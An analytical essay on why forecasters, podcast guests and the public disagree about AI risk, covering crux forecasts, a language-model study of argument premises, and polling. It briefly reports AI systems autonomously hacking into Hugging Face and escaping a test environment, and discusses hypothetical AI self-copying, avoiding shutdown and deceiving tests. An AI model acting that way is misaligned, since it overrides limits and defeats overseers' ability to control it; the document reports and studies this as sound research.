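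Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by their *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to improve her forecast. A crux scores well if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and the answer would change her mind a lot. In their example, a concerned forecaster puts catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two average to her present estimate, as consistency requires:

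0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The score also needs a measure of how large each change is. For a move from an old probability *p* to a new probability *q*, the researchers use

size of change = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Using natural logarithms, the size of the fall to 6.2% is 0.123 and the size of the rise to 29.7% is 0.006. Weighting them by their chances gives 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. The same calculation gives 0.562 for learning with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as certainty. At least half of the concerned participants had a best crux worth at least that much to them, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth at least 9.5%.

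The table shows the median answers for six of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
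| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
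| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Learning whether the first event had happened would do the most to bring the two sides together. The event would occur if METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found all three abilities in leading models. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair of opponents, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake began at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever evaluators found, but Yael's would rise to 30.5% if they found the abilities, widening the gap to about 30 points, and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, narrowing it to about 19.

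Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The gap they should expect in 2030 is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Resolving one of the best cruxes that the 22 people found in eight weeks would therefore close about one point, or roughly 5%, of the gap.

Even that small narrowing depends on Yael being too pessimistic about the near future, because it comes from using a combined probability of the discovery that is lower than Yael's. By Yael's own figures, the average of the two outcomes is 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%, or 22.9%, which is where Yael started. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is about 20.9 points. If everyone knew that evaluators would find nothing, about 85% of the disagreement would remain.

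Small expected changes in a forecast don't show that the forecaster is stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe she has more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The researchers also asked about each event separately, so several events together might change a forecast more than any one of them.

The events that mattered most to one side seldom mattered to the other. Concerned participants would lower their risk estimate to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, and raise it to 40% if two major powers went to war. The median sceptic's estimate would not change after such an agreement, and would rise only from 0.12% to 0.2% after such a war. Sceptics cared more about whether weapons able to kill everyone were coming, and whether an AI had swung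 an election on its own initiative. Some popular topics, such as faster US economic growth or compulsory testing of AI systems, made no difference to the median person on either side.

Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean, so the same event could push their forecasts in opposite directions. The organisers asked what they would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said they would think catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, with the majority finding such growth reassuring. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that very powerful AI had arrived.

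### A thousand years instead of a century

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Their median estimates of the probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

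The two groups differed mainly over when these things would happen. Concerned participants put most of the risk before 2100 (35%, against the sceptics' 7.6%). They gave 1% for the period from 2200 to 3023, while the sceptics gave 20%. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

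The sceptics expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought it would need another three and a half centuries to take charge. They explained that many important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would probably lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision; the concerned group put the chance at 4%. The concerned group thought AI could act through computers and through people it paid or blackmailed, so it would not have to wait for robots.

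The two sides agree slightly less about the next thousand years than it appears, because two people can give the same total while fearing quite different things. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the question about AI taking charge hard to interpret, because it could include a future in which people hand decisions to AI advisers that serve them well, or one in which humans gradually turn into machines.

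When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%, so the strict definition of catastrophe was not the main reason the groups disagreed.

A low estimate also does not make someone an advocate of rapid development. Several sceptics described themselves as worried. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies, since both were "too damn high". The project measured how likely people thought disaster was, and some of the people it called sceptics may well hold the AI-caution position.

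### Different starting points

The last possibility was that the groups had different views of the world beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so the end of humanity within a century would be extraordinary. The concerned group noted that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They thought it would be extraordinary for people to keep living safely alongside something much more intelligent. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making such a claim.

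They also disagreed about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. The sceptics thought that such arguments usually turn out to be wrong in practice, and one cited the fears about the Y2K computer bug. The concerned participants replied that past experience is a poor guide to something without precedent. The study of podcast arguments mentioned earlier found a similar divide.

A concerned participant, alias Teshi, noticed that the two sides set up the problem in opposite ways. Sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned people list what must go right for it to survive. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. If a catastrophe needs five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival needs five safeguards, each with a 95% chance of holding, the probability that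 at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, and neither calculation contains an absurd step. A careful person would try both approaches but would still have to decide which list described the world better.

These findings fit sincere disposition better than the other explanations. The differences persisted through weeks of argument and concerned what counts as good evidence, which people can honestly disagree about. The tournament also supports this explanation, since superforecasters there gave lower estimates for dangers unrelated to AI as well. Strategic framing probably didn't cause the differences, because the researchers published everyone's comments under aliases and nobody's employer or public reputation depended on them.

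But the project did not measure anyone's outlook before they had thought about AI, so it cannot show whether their outlook shaped their view of AI or the reverse. Superforecasters may have learned to expect slow change from forecasting itself. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Over seven months, a forecast that things will stay much as they are is usually right, and people become superforecasters by being right. Expecting slow change may be sound in general, or it may mislead them about the next seventy years.

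Motivated reasoning may also contribute to the disagreement. Both groups have reason to hope that their own methods can be trusted on AI, since superforecasters rely on past frequencies and safety researchers on theoretical arguments with many steps. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement comes from influences unrelated to evidence.

They also suggest that personality might play a part. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so they may be more conscientious. But the concerned participants may simply have had busier jobs, and many superforecasters are used to this kind of project. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences, but neither group took a personality test.

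### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. If superforecasters as a group became worried, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%, about ten times its starting level.

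Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects an expectation of new evidence than group cues, though it fits both explanations. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something important, and you would expect it to convince you too. One sceptic, Gus, said of the alignment researchers that "it would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind". The organisers could have separated the two explanations by asking what participants would do if their peers had changed their minds for a bad reason, such as fashion or funding.

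Either way, the answers help to explain why the argument changed so few minds. People gave little weight to their opponents' opinions because they did not trust their opponents' way of thinking. That can be reasonable, but an expert who changes sides will then mostly influence the side she is leaving. Sceptics were slightly more distrustful, in that they would take less notice of reassured alignment researchers than concerned participants would of worried superforecasters.

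### Objections to the study

Twenty-two people are too few to represent any wider group, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed. The study can show that deep disagreement sometimes survives eight weeks of discussion, but not how often. People with moderate views might have moved further. The study also had no comparison group that made both estimates without the discussions. People chosen for extreme estimates tend to give somewhat less extreme ones when asked again, which may explain part of the fall in the concerned group's estimates.

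A more specific worry is that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, paid for the project. Its staff also recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side. There is little sign that it influenced the main finding, which would have disappointed a funder hoping to convert the sceptics. But people whom one foundation recommends are likely to share friends and reading, so the concerned experts' views could be those of one social circle rather than of AI experts in general. AI researchers from elsewhere might have argued quite differently.

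The cruxes depend on participants' guesses about how they would react to events, and these guesses were unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes estimating the risk of catastrophe if AI had caused two deadly or very expensive disasters by 2030, their median estimate was 37%. When they later spent an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%. They also expected new policies to change their estimates only a little, yet several lowered their estimates substantially when politicians began to pay attention to AI. With so few participants, chance could also have produced much of the ranking of cruxes.

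Adversarial collaborations on other topics have also ended without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but often came away with a more refined view of the problem.

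### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Neither group can therefore cite a better overall record as a reason to trust its forecasts for 2100.

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, though both groups underestimated it. The median superforecaster expected an AI to first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. If a single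 event with those probabilities occurred, it would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so an observer who began with even odds between the two views would become about 72% confident in the experts' view.

This weakens one of the sceptics' reasons for calm, that technology moves more slowly than enthusiasts expect. It does not directly affect their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or their doubt that an AI would want to.

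Most of the cruxes have until 2030 to resolve, but some are already close. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any of the unsolved problems on Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved using AI in November 2026. The answer will be yes if the judges agree that AI supplied the key pieces. The sceptics had thought a yes more likely than the concerned group did, but neither group expected it to affect their estimates much, so it may barely change the dispute.

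People disagree about whether AI can beat superforecasters. In 2026 the institute announced that several AI models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared steadily improving models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but *AI forecasting in 2026* also doubts such claims of parity and notes that professionals still led individual bots on another leaderboard. The crux requires more than parity, because AI would have to beat the median of ten superforecasters on the same hundred questions.

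Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI. OpenAI's models may have come close to meeting it when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because autonomous hacking counts as seeking power. But OpenAI paused some training, which may not count as trying to disable or destroy the system. If the judges decided that it did, the median sceptic's forecast would move only to 0.2%.

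The same incident is relevant to the crux about whether an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, though that crux requires more than escaping from a test environment. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that one of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the others for a model that needs specialised hardware, and might take a team of human engineers. Sceptics and concerned participants could easily disagree about whether meeting only some of the criteria counts.

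A newer project asks people for their forecasts repeatedly, so it doesn't depend on their guesses about how they would react. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public. In its eighth round, the panel repeated a question it had last asked in its first round, in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters had both revised their forecasts.

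Sceptical forecasters can therefore change their minds. But revising their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive would not by itself end the disagreement, because in 2023 the two sides already agreed that it would probably arrive this century and disagreed about what would happen next. Repeated surveys could show whether their estimates of the danger also move together as AI systems improve.

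## Reasons given on a podcast, sorted by type

The adversarial collaboration brought opponents together to find out why they disagreed. Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak, who study organisations, studied the same question using arguments that people had already made in public. They posted their paper, *Why They Disagree*, in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where Fridman, an AI researcher, holds two- to three-hour interviews with scientists, executives and writers. The revised version covers 1,943 conclusions about AI from 364 guest appearances.

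The researchers wanted to know what kind of disagreement divides optimists from pessimists. If two people both want humanity to survive but disagree about whether a safeguard would work, an experiment might lead them to agree. If they agree about the safeguard but one of them would accept a higher risk of extinction to cure diseases, no experiment will help and they can only bargain.

### Turning interviews into premises

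One language model divided each interview into topics. Two others, working separately, summarised what the guest had said about AI and broke it down into conclusions and their premises. The first model then compared their work and wrote the final version. The models also sorted the premises into five types. The examples below come from arguments by Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligence.

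| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a term covers | Existential risk means that humanity is destroyed (Yampolskiy) |
| Fact | Something is or was so | Current AI systems already behave in unintended ways (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Society will improve its safeguards as AI becomes more capable (LeCun) |
| Cause | One thing brings about or prevents another | Gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures (LeCun) |
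| Value | Something is good or bad | It would be bad for people to lose meaning and purpose (Yampolskiy) |

A reason's type depends on how the speaker presents it. A guest who says AI will take most office jobs is making a forecast. If he says cheap software leads companies to lay off clerks, he is citing a cause, though he may expect the same outcome.

Speakers leave a lot out, so the models also added any premise that an argument needed to make sense. For example, LeCun pointed out that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. That is relevant to AI only if AI safety will develop in a similar way, so the models added that premise. In the first version of the study, 96% of the arguments were missing at least one premise. The guests left more than 90% of the value premises unstated, perhaps because they thought them too obvious to mention.

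The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and dropped the pairs that were compatible or concerned different things. The final analysis included 7,477 of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk (81%), 35% of those on jobs and 25% of those on AI companionship. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about jobs are often compatible, since AI could create many new jobs and still put truck drivers out of work.

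### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The first version listed 12 premises from LeCun's argument and 31 from Yampolskiy's. As in his dispute with Bengio, LeCun assumes that AI will improve gradually and that designers can control it. He adds that gradual progress gives people time to make AI safe and that intelligence does not bring a desire for power.

Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible. He argues that developers don't design today's systems directly, and that they discover some of the systems' abilities only after release. He also argues that no test can prove a system isn't deceiving them, and that a single failure could be fatal. The models added five value premises he had not stated, including that the destruction of humanity would be bad.

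LeCun and Yampolskiy contradict each other in several places. For instance, LeCun expects safety measures to develop alongside AI, while Yampolskiy thinks they are already far behind. But some of their disagreements follow from others. If nobody can control superintelligence, extra time to work on safety won't help much. The models therefore selected whether designers can control advanced AI as the *root disagreement*, meaning one that doesn't depend on any other. The revised version analyses the two men again and lists seven disagreements, three of them roots.

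The first version classifies this root as a disagreement about fact, which is odd because nobody has built the machine yet. LeCun's claim that design can control behaviour could just as well count as a cause. The list of premises the models extracted includes Yampolskiy's conclusion that control is impossible but omits the comparison he uses to support it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

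The disagreement between Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another pair in the revised version, has two roots. Yudkowsky describes an AI that finds security flaws, escapes onto the internet and improves itself on computers that nobody is watching closely. Andreessen says that such arguments cannot be tested and that they contradict themselves. They also disagree about whether an AI could kill everyone, but the models classify that as a consequence, since anyone who finds the story contradictory will not expect it to happen. Their disagreement about the future is therefore partly about what counts as evidence.

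### Results for existential risk, jobs and companionship

The shares in brackets are those expected by chance, for comparison with the results. In the first version, for example, LeCun and Yampolskiy used 43 premises between them, of which 20 were facts and 5 were values. If their root disagreement had fallen on one of these premises at random, there would have been a 47% chance that it concerned a fact and a 12% chance that it concerned a value. The expected shares are the averages of such figures over all the pairs.

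| Root disagreements | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definitions | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Guests cite many facts but seldom contradict each other about them. On existential risk they mostly disagree about what causes what, and on jobs mostly about what will happen. Values and definitions seem to be a more common source of disagreement on companionship, but this could be chance. The 255 pairs on that topic come from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, so a single unusual argument affects many pairs. After allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the share of pairs rooted in values is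 between 9 percentage points below and 17 above the expected figure. Even on companionship, guests most often disagree about what causes what.

The low share of values among root disagreements on existential risk depends on how the models separate roots from consequences. Values make up 16.1% of all disagreements on the subject, almost exactly the expected share, but the models tend to classify them as consequences of something else. This may be partly because speakers usually say what will happen before they say how bad it would be, so disagreements about values tend to come late in the argument and can easily look like consequences.

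Comparing the two versions of *Why They Disagree* supports the same conclusion. The first version allowed only one root per pair, the earliest, and values made up just 1.2% of the roots. According to its abstract, neither existential risk nor jobs "involves significant disagreements on moral values". The revised version allows several roots per pair, and the share of values is nine times as high, while the share of definitions fell from 17.3% to 4.0%. The shares for causes, forecasts and facts changed by about three points at most, so they are much safer to rely on.

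### Guests, models and human checks

Fridman's guests are not typical of people who argue about AI. In the first version, about 88% of those who discussed its risks were men, more than 60% were academics or technology executives, and few worked in government. The reasons guests give also depend on the questions they are asked. Fridman opened his interview with Yampolskiy by asking for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilisation, and a guest defending a forecast will naturally talk about causes. If Fridman had asked what risk would be worth taking for a cure for cancer, he would have heard more about values.

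Paired guests were usually not talking to each other and may have spoken years apart. The revised version pairs Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio on jobs, though their interviews are more than 300 episodes apart. If one guest said in 2019 that no machine could hold a conversation and another said in 2025 that many could, they would appear to disagree even though both were right when they spoke. Conclusions also became more pessimistic after ChatGPT was released, but that may only reflect whom Fridman invited.

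The arguments the models extracted seem faithful to what the guests said. Two people separately checked 200 of them. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 without reservation. The check did not cover the later, harder steps of finding conflicts, classifying them and choosing the roots.

The only evidence of how accurate those steps were is how often the models agreed. On existential risk, 74% of the conflicts in the final list were found by both of the models that worked separately. The two models agreed on the type of 85% of the conflicts they had matched, and both chose the final answer about whether a conflict was a root 73% of the time. If errors at each step are independent, both models supported the final result at every step for fewer than half of the conflicts (0.74 × 0.85 × 0.73 ≈ 0.46). The final answers may still be right, because the third model could choose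 the better of two suggestions. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

One likely mistake, which people also make, is to treat a disagreement about values as one about causes. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, showed 95 Americans a short conversation in which two managers disagree about opening a nursery at work. In one version, the managers argue about absenteeism and legal liability, and readers rated causes as the source of the disagreement at 4.1 out of 5 and values at 2.2. In the other, they argue about what is right and fair, and readers rated values at 3.5 and causes almost as high, at 3.3. *Why They Disagree* mentions that language models diagnosed such conflicts nearly as well as people but attributed them to causes too often. If the models in the podcast study made the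 same error, more than 11.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk are about values.

### What stated reasons reveal about motives

The researchers make no claim about guests' motives. They assume only that guests are trying to be coherent, whether or not they are sincere.

Three investors could each tell Fridman that AI will be safe because engineers will correct its faults gradually, as they did with jet engines. One might have built jet engines and always believed this. Another might have found the comparison convincing soon after buying shares in an AI company. The third might privately have doubts but know that senators listen to the podcast. The models would extract the same premises from all three, so those premises cannot show whether an investor is speaking from sincere disposition, motivated reasoning or strategic framing.

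The results don't test the information account well either. The method detects only contradictions, and a guest who has never heard of an experiment will not contradict it. So guests could differ because they know different things, even though facts don't make up more of the roots.

The guests' jobs offer weak evidence about why their views differ. Across all AI topics, the odds of reaching an optimistic rather than a pessimistic conclusion were about 2.2 times as high for industry leaders as for academics. Material interest could explain this, but so could selection or what leaders have learned from working with the technology.

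People may also present a disagreement about values as a disagreement about forecasts. Someone who would accept a considerable risk to humanity for the sake of progress may find it easier to say that the risk is small, and someone who hates the idea of a world run by machines may find it easier to say that the machines will kill us. Sometimes a remark could express either a forecast or a value. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", which may mean that he thinks it more likely than the other dangers or that he minds it more. The remark also suited Meta, his employer at the time, which let other people download and use its models.

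Two features of the study make it less likely that hidden values explain the results. The first is that the models add unstated premises, so a guest can't keep a value out of the analysis just by not mentioning it. This works only when the argument has a gap that the value alone can fill, as when Yampolskiy moves from the risk of extinction to the conclusion that the risk is unacceptable. If a speaker who likes taking risks says instead that AI will almost certainly be safe, his argument is complete without that value, and the models have no gap to fill.

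The other is that the method does find clashes of values on other subjects. Altman and Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, and two of their four root disagreements are about how to judge a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them. The method can therefore identify such disagreements when guests express them openly. But guests may be less open about extinction, where the study finds few clashes of values, than about jobs, because extinction is the subject on which they have most reason to disguise their values. Dalio risks nothing by saying that society owes something to displaced workers, whereas an executive who said he would accept a 5% chance of human extinction in return for faster medical progress would probably regret it.

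Values may make up a small share of the reasons simply because almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and values have little bearing on whether someone thinks it is likely. They matter more to whether someone thinks governments should slow AI down, but the study sorted conclusions only by whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

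The study is more useful for identifying what opponents would need to investigate. On jobs, the economist Paul Krugman denied that robots were taking everyone's work, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that software could already replace many routine office jobs and that losses would accelerate. Statistics can show what is happening to those jobs now, and the forecast can be checked later. The researchers consider jobs the easiest of the three debates to resolve.

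Evidence could do much less to settle the disagreement between Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda says that 80% of conversations with Replika make users feel better. Huberman is uneasy about AI personas on dating sites because he prefers real human contact. He could accept her figure and keep his opinion, since he doesn't deny that a machine can make people feel better.

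Existential risk falls somewhere in between. The first version sorted the disagreements about causes into 63 questions and found that most reflect the same division between optimists, who see AI as something people design, and pessimists, who see it as something that develops in ways its makers can't foresee. Experiments or simulations could directly test some of these questions, such as what a particular regulation would do. Research could narrow the range of reasonable answers to others, such as whether safeguards will keep working as AI becomes more capable. The researchers doubt that evidence can help much in answering the most basic questions, such as whether danger comes from human misuse or is inherent in advanced AI.

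The revised version also lists the arguments behind each side's conclusions, which makes it easier to find useful tests. For example, five guests argued that AI will have no wish to dominate because, unlike people, it did not evolve by natural selection. Developers can check whether an AI resists being switched off when nobody has trained it to. Resistance would count against the argument, but if the AI didn't resist, a pessimist could still say that a more capable system might behave differently.

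Optimists on the podcast had fewer arguments in common than pessimists did. On whether people can control an advanced AI, optimists made 29 arguments of 12 kinds, and half of those kinds came from only one guest each. Pessimists made 35 arguments of 8 kinds, and 14 of the 35 were versions of the argument that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would push humanity aside. This fits Nuño Sempere's suspicion that the worried side has spent more time developing its arguments. A convincing answer to the pessimists' most common argument would therefore affect many of their arguments, while refuting one optimist's argument would leave most of the others unaffected.

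It is less certain that people find disagreements about causes easier to resolve than disagreements about values. Readers of the nursery conversation thought the managers were equally likely to agree whether they differed over causes or values. In a follow-up with 463 people, agreement seemed harder to reach when the disagreement was about causes. Only a third experiment, which measured expectations in more detail, supported the idea that disagreements about values are harder to resolve. All three asked bystanders about imaginary managers, who had no careers or reputations that depended on being right.

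## The public: temperament, jobs and party

The public's opinions are a better test of sincere disposition, material interest and group cues than those of Lex Fridman's guests or the people who came to hear Nate Soares at Harvard. Many of the guests had a company, a book or a reputation to think about. Most people have no such stake in AI and no audience to influence. They gain nothing by exaggerating their alarm or hope in an anonymous survey, so strategic framing can explain little of what they say. They also didn't choose the subject, whereas the Harvard audience did.

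Most Americans lean towards caution on AI. In October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The month before, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI.

Few Americans want AI to develop faster. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. In that survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. Even if everyone content with the present pace counts as pro-progress, that group is only about a fifth of the public. Surveys are therefore more useful for explaining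 why some people worry more than others than for explaining the views of enthusiasts like Marc Andreessen.

### Temperament

If sincere disposition explains views on AI, people who are cautious in general should be cautious about AI too. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about how much they worried about 16 possible problems, from low-quality AI content to armed drones and superintelligence. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two worries was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

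A general tendency to worry would produce this pattern, since AI plagiarism and armed drones, for example, have little logical connection. The mood affiliation that Tyler Cowen describes would too. But a belief about AI, such as that the companies building it are careless, could also produce it. Some people may simply choose high numbers whatever the question.

The study then used 12 characteristics, including age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and knowledge of AI, to predict each person's overall level of worry. Together they explained 8% of the variation. Twelve characteristics unrelated to worry would explain about 3% on average by chance in a sample of this size (12 ÷ 402), so the true share is probably nearer 5%. Women worried slightly more than men and spiritual people slightly more than others, with coefficients of 0.25 and 0.12. Political outlook and self-rated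 knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. Temperament may account for some of the unexplained variation, but the study didn't include a personality test.

Risk tolerance measures temperament more directly. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) recorded it in experiments based on a well-known puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In the first two experiments, between 41% and 45% of people still took only the second box, compared with between 15% and 26% when its contents had been set by a random device. Across the two experiments, believing that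 an AI had made the prediction multiplied the odds of taking only the second box by about 3.4.

People who liked taking risks left the dollar behind more often, and a link that strong would appear by chance only about three times in 1,000. People who knew more about AI also left it behind more often. Whether people liked or disliked AI had no detectable effect on their choice. The experiment measured how people behave when they think an AI has predicted their actions, not whether they want AI developed more slowly.

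Among the wider public, too, using AI does not necessarily mean approving of its pace. In the February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%). Men and women used chatbots at almost the same rate, but 68% of women thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58% of men. A study that links personality to using or enjoying AI may therefore reveal little about why people want it slowed.

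Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring views on development. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. Proposals that put safety first won about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People on the political left and right had similar preferences. Those who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly. Thinking AI is risky is a large part of the opinion that needs explaining, so this last finding is of limited use as an explanation.

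Temperament also can't explain why opinion changes quickly. Pew regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% less than eight months later, and has stayed close to that level since. People's temperaments don't change that much in eight months. Temperament may explain why one person is more worried than her neighbour, but something else, most likely news about AI, caused the overall rise.

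### Opposition whatever the benefits

Some people object to AI on moral grounds that have little to do with its expected results. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults about several moral statements in October 2025 for a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
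| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Creating AI is a matter of right and wrong | 24.2% | 36.8% | 39.0% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

A person who sincerely agrees with the first statement can accept good news about AI and still oppose creating it. Suppose she hears that an AI system has found a treatment for a serious disease, and raises her estimate that AI will transform medicine from 30% to 60%. She still thinks it is wrong to create AI, because her objection never depended on what AI could do for medicine. An observer who asked only whether she approved of AI might conclude that she had ignored the news, and accuse her of motivated reasoning. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to ask separately what people expect AI to do and whether they think anyone should build it.

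Someone who agrees with the first statement can still change her mind. If she objects because she thinks AI crosses a line humans should respect, an argument about where that line is could persuade her, but a list of benefits could not.

Far fewer than a quarter of Americans probably hold this view so firmly. More people agreed that creating AI was wrong than agreed that it was a matter of right and wrong. Only 19.5% opposed research involving AI, so at least 7% of the sample called creating AI wrong without opposing such research. Some of them may distinguish building AI from using it in a laboratory, but others probably agreed with a strongly worded statement to express unease. Only 7.1% agreed strongly with that statement, which may better indicate how many people would reject AI whatever it achieved.

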